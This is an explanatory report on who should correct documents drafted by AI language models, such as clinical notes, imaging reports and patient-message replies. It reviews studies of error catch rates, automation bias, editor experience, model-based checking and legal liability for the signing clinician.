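# Who should correct expert reports drafted by AI models

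## What a correction is and what it is used for

AI language models now write the first drafts of many documents that professionals used to write from scratch, including clinic notes, imaging reports, replies to patients and police reports. An editor reads the draft and makes any necessary changes, and a signer takes legal responsibility for the final text. In medicine, one physician usually does both jobs. The physician's edits protect the patient, and hospitals and software companies also use them as data.

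In a fictional example, a neurologist sees a patient with epilepsy and numb feet. A phone records the visit, software transcribes the recording, and a model turns the transcript into a structured note. The draft gives the epilepsy drug as "Keppra one pump BID" (BID means twice a day) and describes the numbness as nerve damage "due to" diabetes. The neurologist changes these phrases to "Keppra 500 mg BID" and "likely due to", then signs the note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives both changes as examples of clinicians' edits. The study compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine.

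### Three uses of the same edit

For the patient, the two changes are a check before release. Only the accuracy of the signed note matters here, not where the neurologist found the dose or why "likely" seemed better. The next doctor to open the chart will read 500 mg. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe this kind of drafting at an Amsterdam hospital and state that responsibility stays with the clinician who signs.

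A hospital or a vendor can also count edits to estimate how often the model errs. A common measure is edit distance, the amount of inserting, deleting and replacing needed to turn the draft into the final text. Seegmiller (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment for Patient Message Response Drafting*, likewise judges drafted replies by how much editing they would require of clinicians. By a simple count, the neurologist's draft had two errors. The dose was clearly an error, but whether the hedge was one depends on what the neurologist said in the room. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians about their edits. One complained of saying "possibly" and getting a definitive statement in the draft, which is a model error. Another explained that physicians have to write "likely due to" because there are always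 other possibilities. A physician can add that phrase to a draft that recorded the conversation faithfully, and the edit looks the same as one that corrects a model error.

The third use is training. A developer can show the next model the draft and the signed note, with the signed note as the target. For this use, the dose is the difficult edit. If someone spoke the dose during the visit and the model recorded it wrongly, the correction is a good training example. If the neurologist took 500 mg from a chart that the model never received, training on the correction rewards the model for producing a plausible number without a source. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, call an edit grounded when the information given to the model supports it. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes in a collection of 30,000 visits, all drafted by a commercial product, contain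 at least one ungrounded edit. The estimate is rough, since it combines an automated tagger with a manual check of 20 visits. In their training experiments, which used simulated edits, unfiltered edits made the models less faithful to the patient's records, so a developer may need to exclude even the correction that helped the patient most.

Other edits divide along similar lines.

| Edit | As a check before release | As a count of model errors | As a training example |
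|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a symptom the patient denied aloud, which the draft left out | Useful | Fair | Good |
| Adding a lab result from a chart the model could not see | Useful | Blames the model for missing information | Encourages invention |
| Turning paragraphs into bullet points | Little effect on safety | Inflates the count | Good mainly for that physician's own drafts |
| Changing a correct drug name to a wrong one by a slip | Harmful | Counts an error that was not there | Harmful |

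Developers want edits despite these problems because the alternatives are slow. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) points out that manual review of notes does not scale, that reviewers disagree with one another, and that no single perfect note exists to compare a draft against. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to judge 25 simulated edits, with three judgments per edit, and the 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. Clinicians who use drafting software already correct drafts all day as part of their paid work, so a vendor that keeps both the draft and the corrected version of each note gets expert corrections as a by-product.

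### Where models write the first draft

Notes from recorded visits are the best-documented case. Vendors call the software that drafts them an ambient scribe, and the Irvine interviewers describe it as fast becoming one of the most widely adopted generative AI tools in clinical care. But in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) followed its voluntary introduction in 14 emergency departments from May 2024 to June 2025 and found that clinicians used it for only 8.6% of 315,242 notes.

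Several large American health systems also have models draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. The clinician can edit the draft or ignore it and write a new reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three of the early live pilots, clinicians used only about 12%, 18% and 20% of the drafts.

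In radiology, some models write a whole report from the images, and others write only the impression (a short conclusion), based on findings already written in the report. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, found 101 studies of drafted imaging reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. This research gives little idea of how many hospitals rely on AI drafts. Outside medicine, some American police departments use software that drafts an incident report from body-camera audio, and the officer then edits and signs the draft.

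### The basic terms

Post-editing means correcting a machine's draft instead of writing the text from scratch. The term comes from translation, where ISO (2017) sets requirements for full human post-editing of machine output and for post-editors' skills. In a clinic note, a post-editor might change "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition". Much of the work is like this. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly deleted, merged and reorganized what the model had written.

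An omission error leaves out something true and important. Several of the Irvine clinicians had asked about a symptom, heard the patient deny it, and found no trace of the exchange in the draft. A commission error states something false. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe a telephone consultation in which the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally come next but was impossible by phone. The draft note still had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Omissions are probably harder to catch because the editor has to recognize what is absent, as *For the record* observes in its review of such tools.

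Psychologists use "omission error" and "commission error" for mistakes made by the person using the machine. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from earlier research on automation, in which someone commits an omission error by missing a problem that the machine failed to flag, and a commission error by following the machine's wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counts errors in this way. This report uses the terms for errors in the text, so a physician who signs the note with the invented examination has let a commission error through.

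Many such lapses come from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians with this bias accept the system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. Meijer and de Jong once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft, after a patient had talked about a past cancer. They admit that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and they found that habit unsafe with a model's drafts.

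Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later judgement, even when the judge means to think independently. Suppose a draft report calls the narrowing of an artery "mild". A radiologist who would have written "moderate" without the draft looks carefully at the images and settles on "mild to moderate". The draft changed the radiologist's conclusion despite the careful check, so automation bias would be too simple an explanation.

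The catch rate is the share of a draft's real errors that the editor corrects. If a discharge summary contains four errors and the editor fixes three, the catch rate is 75%. An editor who rewrites twenty sentences but fixes only one of the four errors has a catch rate of 25%. In ordinary work, nobody can calculate the catch rate because nobody knows how many errors the draft contained. Someone has to find the errors independently, and the total depends heavily on how strict that person is.

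Fox and colleagues measured how much the strictness of a review affects the number of errors it confirms. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and told two AI models to refute every suspected error they defensibly could. Even so, 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one error that survived. They then changed only the instruction to the reviewing model and tested it on a sample of the suspected errors. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict wording and 79.0% under a lenient wording. A catch rate therefore means little without a description of how the list of errors was compiled.

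### Drafts that nobody changed

A physician who signs a draft without changing it may have read it and found nothing wrong, read it and missed an error, or not read it at all. The draft and the signed report are identical in all three cases, so comparing them does not show which occurred.

Physicians leave AI drafts unchanged often enough to matter. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which the vendor reported how much of the draft remained in each of 960 notes. Physicians had left 143 of them (14.9%) exactly as the model wrote them, but a hospital can't tell from this figure whether those drafts were perfect.

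Records of editing time also may not show whether a clinician read a draft before signing it. Kashiouris and colleagues measured editing time from the first keystroke or cursor placement to the signature, leaving out any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. They also excluded notes that contained text but had zero seconds of editing, because they considered that value implausible. This exclusion is reasonable for a study of workload, but it would remove both the notes of clinicians who read the draft attentively and signed without placing the cursor and the notes of those who never looked at it.

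Absurd errors are occasionally more informative than plausible ones. Meijer and de Jong saw pantoprazole, a stomach drug, come out as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Anyone reading that line would probably notice the error, so finding it in a signed note would be decent evidence that nobody had read the line. An invented physical examination doesn't provide the same evidence, because it looks like a real one.

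A clinician answering a patient message can also ignore the draft and write a new reply, which leaves no corrections even if the draft was dangerous. The low rates of use in the live pilots may mean that the drafts were bad, or only that clinicians found it quicker to type two sentences of their own.

### Drafts that somebody changed

A changed draft is better evidence than an unchanged one that somebody engaged with it, but the change may fix an error, reflect a personal preference or add a mistake.

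Most of the edits at Irvine look like repairs, but the study could not confirm that they were. Of the 713 edited passages that Guo and colleagues coded, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 27.3% involved medication, and only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. The coders had no recordings of the visits and did not verify the drafts or the clinicians' revisions. They say that the text alone cannot show why a clinician made a given edit.

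Interviews at the same institution suggest that clinicians edit drafts for mixed reasons. Seventeen of the 30 clinicians mentioned keeping the record accurate, for example after a draft had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary needs, and 26 wanted a more professional or quicker-to-read note. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. These figures count clinicians, so they don't show what share of edits was made for each reason. Because the reasons vary, it is unsafe to treat every change of clinical content as a model error.

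Physicians' tastes also differ widely. In the pilot with the 143 untouched notes, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts* likewise found differences between clinicians too large for specialty to explain. If a vendor compares two models by how many words physicians change, the result may reflect which physicians used which model. Length creates a similar problem. One drafted reply in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* was 103 words long, and the physician sent 59. The edit distance would be large even if the draft contained no false statements.

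Some edits make the text worse. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, either by correcting the model's answer directly or by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. Many of the doctors' other edits adapted a generic answer to Indian practice and to what their patients expected. Those edits were useful to the patient, but they don't mean the original answer was false.

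A hospital can't tell which of these happened just by comparing the two texts. To count errors or choose training examples, it also needs the recording and whatever part of the chart the model received. For an edit like "likely due to", it may have to ask the physician.

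## Choosing who corrects

Hospitals mostly leave correction to whoever signs the report, and the physician who wrote "likely due to" is often the only person who knows why they wrote it. The other candidates are a second expert paid only to review, a junior or allied professional (such as a transcriptionist or a resident, a doctor in specialist training), a panel of reviewers, and another model. An editor adds little if they have the same information as the drafting model and tend to make the same mistakes, so the table lists those two properties first. Pay and liability vary by country and contract, so the entries describe common arrangements.

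| Editor | What they know that the model did not | Independence from the draft | Pay and liability | How many exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | What they saw, examined and intended | Low, since they usually read the draft first and have their own reasons for wording it a certain way | Rarely any separate pay for editing; liable for the signed text | One for each document |
| Second expert | The specialty, but not the patient | High only if they reach a view before seeing the draft | A specialist's fee; liability depends on the contract | Few, and most have their own caseload |
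| Junior or allied professional | The recording, if they listen to it | Moderate, though they may defer to the signer | A lower wage; the signer stays liable | More than there are specialists |
| Panel | Whatever its members know between them | High if they work separately | Several fees; liability is unclear unless one member signs | Rare outside screening and research |
| Another model | Only what someone gives it, such as the chart | Often low, because models share errors | Cents per document; it can't be sued | No practical limit |

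### The signer

The clinician who signs a clinic note was in the room, so they know which foot was numb and what the examination found. They also know which drug they decided against without saying so, which a model working from a recording can't know. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians' edits at Irvine included adding details particular to their specialty and turning patients' descriptions into objective assessments, which is hard to do without having examined the patient.

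The signer is also affected by any errors in the note, because they may use it to treat the same patient next month and are the obvious person to sue. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. This fear should encourage careful checking, but it can also lead to defensive wording that doesn't make the note more accurate.

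How much the signer knows depends on the document. A radiologist has the images but may never have met the patient. A police officer who signs an AI-drafted incident report was at the scene but may have to defend their own conduct there.

Signers have weaknesses as editors too. They are usually in a hurry. Most of the clinicians interviewed at Irvine mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons for their edits. A physician whose fee depends on what the note documents has a reason to overlook an examination that the model invented. Signers have also usually read the draft before they start correcting it, so anchoring may already have affected their judgment. And they have trouble catching their own mistakes. If a physician says the wrong dose aloud and the model records it faithfully, the physician may well approve it.

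### What transcriptionists caught before the physician signed

The best-known figure in favor of having the signer correct reports mostly reflects corrections by someone else, a professional transcriptionist. *For the record* states that human review makes a meaningful difference, reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied notes that physicians had dictated in 2016, before language models drafted clinical notes. Speech recognition software typed each dictation, the transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it.

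The researchers carefully transcribed 217 recordings from 144 physicians at two American health systems and compared all three versions of each note with their own transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors | Errors of any kind per 100 words |
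|---|---|---|---|
| After speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 7.4 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 0.4 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 0.3 |

The number of significant errors fell by 447, of which 427 (96%) were removed at the transcriptionist's stage. The physicians then removed about half of the remaining errors.

This does not prove that transcriptionists are better editors than physicians. The physicians received only the errors that a professional had already missed, which were probably harder to find. They also added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37, which no transcriptionist could have done. The researchers used the recording as the standard of correctness, so physicians got little credit for fixing something they had misspoken. The researchers also consulted the transcriptionist's version while preparing that standard, which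 may have made the transcriptionists look slightly better.

Still, some physicians did not read closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they type a row of question marks for the physician to replace. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 signed notes, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Half the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature, so many physicians were checking them after their memory of the dictation had faded. One dictated order was for oxycodone, an opioid, "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

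Ambient scribes usually send the draft straight to the physician. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is not evidence for that arrangement, because it includes the transcriptionist's corrections. Zhou and colleagues warned that moving all the editing to clinicians could increase errors if they lacked the time to review properly.

A transcriptionist might remove a smaller share of errors today, because a language model's mistakes usually read better than those of the 2016 software, which produced lines like "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 days". But someone listening to the recording could still notice that a telephone consultation had no physical examination. *For the record* mentions one service in which human scribes review the ambient drafts, but the result it gives for that service is a 12.1% rise in a measure of billable work, not a change in errors.

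### How much experience the editor needs

A junior editor costs less, but may be more easily impressed by fluent text. Two experiments outside medicine tested inexperienced editors directly.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference, and analyzed the work of 297. Some received a paper's published, human-written abstract, and others received a version by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When the researchers did not reveal the source, participants changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI text than in the human text. People with a doctorate, however, edited the AI text more heavily. The researchers suggest that academic experience helps people notice the oddities of AI writing, while less experienced authors take its fluency as a sign of quality.

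That explanation is plausible, and participants did rate the AI abstracts as more readable (73 against 68 out of 100). But the experiment counted changes rather than errors, so the doctorate holders may just have had stronger preferences. Lighter editing also did no obvious harm. Reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0% of the edited human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

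*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring missed errors. In the study, 30 people with no experience of audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen, each wrote a description of one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. In an origami video, the draft told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees instead of 90, and one of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft misplaced a circle on a diagram of a neuron. A professional describer flagged the mistake, but only two of 15 novices changed the sentence.

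Some novices also added errors. One changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although nothing in the video identified the red sauce.

A cooking video in the same study suggests that inexperience isn't the whole explanation. The video displayed the instruction "1/2 tsp baking powder", which both AI drafts left out. Of the 16 novices who wrote from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight novices who edited the better draft restored it, and one of the six who edited a cluttered draft that needed many repairs did. The groups are tiny, but editing a draft seems to have distracted novices from an instruction they would otherwise have noticed. No professionals edited the same drafts, so the study doesn't show how much training would have helped.

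Radiology residents proofread reports well in one test and badly in another. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists a set of 100 reports containing 64 planted errors. Residents found about half of the errors, while qualified and senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarizes an earlier test in which residents and qualified radiologists both found 80.0% and senior radiologists found 89.3%. Both tests measured how well readers proofread text, which is a different skill from judging whether a drafted report fits the images without simply accepting it.

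I would therefore have a junior editor make the checks that need only the evidence in front of them, such as comparing a note with its recording, but I would not rely on them to dispute a diagnosis.

### A second expert or a panel

A second expert knows the field but not the patient, so correction by a second expert works best where the evidence is on file, as in mammography, where a second radiologist can look at the same images. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review the mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The first reader was sometimes an AI system and sometimes another radiologist.

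The second readers corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers and 193 of 394 false alarms, with each breast counted separately. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly and raised 55 new false alarms. Although they were specialists with no other task and had the full evidence on screen, they corrected less than half of the first reader's errors. Seeing the first reader's marks may have contributed to this, but the study had no group that worked without them.

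Knowing whether the first reader was a person or an AI system helped the second readers. They made a correction in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. A reviewer should probably know that a model wrote the draft.

Finding enough experts is a harder problem. Senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals already review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If a hospital adds AI drafts to that workload, the second expert will not have time to check them properly.

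A panel can be more independent if its members work separately and someone settles their disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes multiple readers as routine in research cohorts and clinical trials, where reliable labels justify the expense. The study replaced one of two human readers of eye photographs with an AI system and kept a human arbitrator. This substantially reduced the human workload, and accuracy was comparable in selected settings.

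How a panel decides and how it is paid also matter. Hazra and colleagues used three reviewers for each abstract and paid a bonus to those whose score on a randomly chosen abstract came within 10 points of the group's median. This discourages careless scoring, but it would deny the bonus to a reviewer who scored an abstract far below the others because only they noticed a fatal dose. A majority vote would overrule the same reviewer. One well-supported objection should be enough to stop a draft that could harm someone.

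### Another model

Models are already fast and accurate at finding contradictions within a text. Wang and colleagues gave 300 radiology reports, all containing real errors, to three radiologists and to Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Typical errors included a fracture described as on the right in one section and on the left in another. The model found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while the radiologists managed 45% to 67%. It took about 6 seconds per report, compared with about a minute for the radiologists. Neither the radiologists nor the model saw the images, so they could not have caught a nonexistent nodule that a report described consistently.

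False alarms are common when errors are rare. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, only 16% of the flags from the best of three setups were correct. People had to check 88 of every 1,000 reports to find about a dozen errors.

Models are also poor at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and tested whether a model scored the flawed note lower, which would happen half the time by chance. Across eight ways of setting up the task, models succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Results improved when the model first had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods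 still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the clean ones. The paper cites an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so a person may add most by checking for omissions.

The second model may also share the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

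People's errors seem to overlap less than models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Editing differs from answering exam questions and forecasting, so the errors of a drafting model and a checking model could overlap more or less than this. However, when Fox and colleagues added a second model family and a tiebreaker to the stricter reviewing model in their audit of commercial scribes, the share of notes flagged rose by only one percentage point.

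Giving the checking model information that the drafting model lacked may therefore help more than using a model from a different company. For example, a checking model with access to the patient's medication list can catch a wrong dose that the drafting model had no way to check, even if the two models are otherwise identical.

### What jurors blame the signer for

The signer will still be responsible for the text, whichever of these editors a hospital adds. Radiologists disagree about whether that is fair. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted the manufacturer to share it.

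Experiments with mock jurors suggest how real jurors might assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. When the AI system had found it, nearly three-quarters did.

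The same research group then varied how the radiologist worked. In every version of the case, the AI system correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already available. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The mistake and the injury were the same, so participants seem to have given the radiologist some credit for diligence in reading the scan twice.

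These results mean that a signer takes a legal risk by deleting a finding from a draft, because the finding may turn out to be real and the draft will show that the model reported it. Leaving in a false finding mostly harms the patient, who goes through extra tests and worry. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Signers face less pressure to look for what the draft omitted, since jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed something that the AI system had missed too.

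Reading the scan first, without the draft, would reduce the signer's exposure to liability, but it takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), lead researcher Michael Bernstein calls this a trade-off that each practice has to settle for itself. A physician using an ambient scribe has examined the patient before the draft exists. A radiologist who opens a scan and finds the report already written can't look at the scan first in the same way, unless the software withholds the draft until they have recorded a conclusion.

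The experiments have limits. Participants read a short written case, whereas a real jury would also hear from experts. The AI system was an image detector, not a drafting model, and neither experiment included a radiologist who accepted a false finding.

If the results carry over, adding a checking model creates a new risk for the signer. A physician who receives mostly false alarms will dismiss most of them, and one of those dismissals may later turn out to be a mistake, with the alarm on record. Bernstein's group found that jurors who knew an AI system's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. A hospital that stores the alarms should therefore also record how often they are wrong.

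## How often editors miss errors in an AI draft

In the most direct test so far, physicians failed to correct about two-thirds of the faulty drafts they received. Few other researchers have planted errors in drafts, asked professionals to edit them and counted the errors that remained. Many more have tested how people respond to a single piece of wrong advice from an AI system. Across both kinds of experiment, the reported harm ranges from less than 1% of cases to about 80%. Much of that range arises because some researchers divide by all cases and others only by cases in which the AI system was wrong.

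### Patient messages with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes all four. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach virus.

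In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and 15 failed to notice that ketoacidosis was missing from one draft. Only one physician fixed all four drafts.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in. In a hospital's records, those four or more replies would look as if someone had checked them.

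In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. That trust is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

The experiment had no group that answered the same messages without a draft, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. Faulty drafts were probably also more common in the experiment than in an ordinary inbox. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that, in a separate study, 7% of GPT-4's replies would have been unsafe if sent unedited. If physicians also missed two-thirds of those, about five of every 100 replies would be unsafe when sent, although the miss rate in a real inbox could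 be quite different.

### Drafted imaging reports

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) compared reports that started from an AI draft with reports that started from a standard template. One qualified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, using each method for half of them. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and insert one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding, in half of the cases. An experienced radiologist then looked for clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

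With drafts, the median report took 435 seconds instead of 573, and accuracy was not measurably worse. The signed reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with a draft (8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 without one (11 in 29). These counts are too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

These averages don't give a catch rate because they mix two effects. A correct draft can save a radiologist from an error, and a faulty one can cause an error. Acosta and colleagues compared the reports that began with a faulty draft against the template reports and found no significant difference, but they warned that the groups were small. They did not report how many planted errors survived. About 15 of the 30 drafts should have contained at least one planted error, and only eight significant errors remained in all 30 signed reports. The readers therefore probably removed many planted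 errors, unless most were too minor to count.

The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, so an invented nodule would have been highlighted but nothing would have marked an omitted one. The readers without AI drafts were also editing, because their template described every organ as normal until they changed it. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

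Larger studies of drafted reports exist, but most don't measure how often editors miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies and found only 15 in which clinicians worked with AI text during drafting. They could not combine the results for any outcome because no two studies had measured the same thing in a comparable way, and they rated the certainty of the safety evidence as very low.

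The largest live study here offers some reassurance. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,980 X-ray readings in which radiologists used an AI draft. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient, and other radiologists' ratings of clinical accuracy did not change. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists' reports scored higher for quality when they edited AI drafts (4.36) than reports their colleagues wrote themselves on the same patients (4.12).

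The average rating of reports can stay level or even rise while editors miss most of the serious errors. If 20 of 1,000 drafts contained a dangerous mistake and editors caught five, the other 15 reports would barely change the average, especially if the remaining drafts helped the editors avoid small mistakes.

Radiologists also disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed the same AI reports and made 369 corrections. In 295 of the 369 cases (80%), only one of the three made the correction. Either radiologists often missed errors that a colleague caught, or many of the corrections were matters of judgment. They agreed slightly less on reports that radiologists had written, so the AI text was not the cause. Researchers who plant errors avoid this ambiguity because they know exactly what they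 changed.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments on advice are only indirect evidence about editing. A participant usually gets one answer, such as a diagnosis or a score, and decides whether to accept it. An editor gets a page of text that is mostly right and has to find the wrong sentence first. A physician who would reject a wrong diagnosis when asked about it directly might still miss it in the middle of a letter. But a physician who has examined the patient knows more than a participant who has only read a case description. The results could therefore overstate or understate how much editors miss.

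Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

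The average probably understates the harm from wrong suggestions because it includes three unaltered cases. If both groups performed equally well on those, the raw gap on the altered cases was about 23 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that there was no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that the course did not prevent the harm, but not whether the course reduced it.

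Experience more clearly helps editors catch errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

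| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups looked about equally competent when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its editors only on good drafts would not have identified the inexperienced ones.

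In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, expertise seemed to protect readers fully from the software's errors. Nine readers looked at brain scans on which the software sometimes marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clear without the false marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear in both cases. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so a small effect on the experts could have gone unnoticed. A false mark may also be easier to reject than a false rating, because it shows the reader where to look.

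The opposite error, in which the software fails to mark a finding, did more damage in an eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product. The product had missed 14 cancers, and on those cases the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the product to 39% with it. Of the errors tested in these experiments, these missed cancers are the closest parallel to an omission in a draft report.

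On the 14 normal cases with false marks, the readers did better with the software than without it. Their specificity, the share of normal cases they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%. In one example, the software gave its marks suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that mammogram unaided, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured the readers, as missing marks seem to have done on the cancers.

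Extra evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a model's answer with passages from its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

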